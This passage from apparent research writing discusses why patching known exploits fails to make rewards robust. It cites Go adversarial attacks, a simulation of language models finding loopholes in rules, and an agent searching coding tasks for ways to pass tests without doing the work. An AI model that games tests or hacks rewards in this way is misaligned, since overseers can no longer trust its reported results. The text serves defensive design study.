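Evidence from other areas suggests that training against known exploits helps with those exploits but often fails against new ones. The clearest case is Go, where programs far stronger than any human can lose to simple strategies that other programs have learned. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including repeated training against new attackers. Some defences stopped the earlier attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks belonged to the same broad class as the old ones, so the defences failed to generalise even to similar attacks. These programs learn policies, not rewards, but an outer loop that trains on a list of exploits faces the same problem.

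Patching a reward after each exploit has a similar weakness. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulations in which language models look for loopholes in rules and each round adds patches. Over 100 rounds in five environments, the number of loopholes kept growing. Many patches addressed the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism in place.

A designer can also search for exploits before training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model from Xiaomi, describes an agent that inspects coding tasks for ways to pass the tests without doing the work. The agent checks for known exploits and looks for new ones. It found many that the developers had not seen in training and that their clean-up procedures didn't cover. A search like this adds to the list of known exploits but can't show that the list is complete.

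Designers of a learned reward should still include known exploits in the training tasks, because the outer loop can't select against exploits that never occur in training. Preventing the agent from altering the reward's inputs protects against more exploits, because it doesn't require the designer to list them in advance. Whenever the agent gains a new action, the designer should train new agents with and without the learned reward. In DoorKey, that comparison would have revealed the problem within 40 runs.
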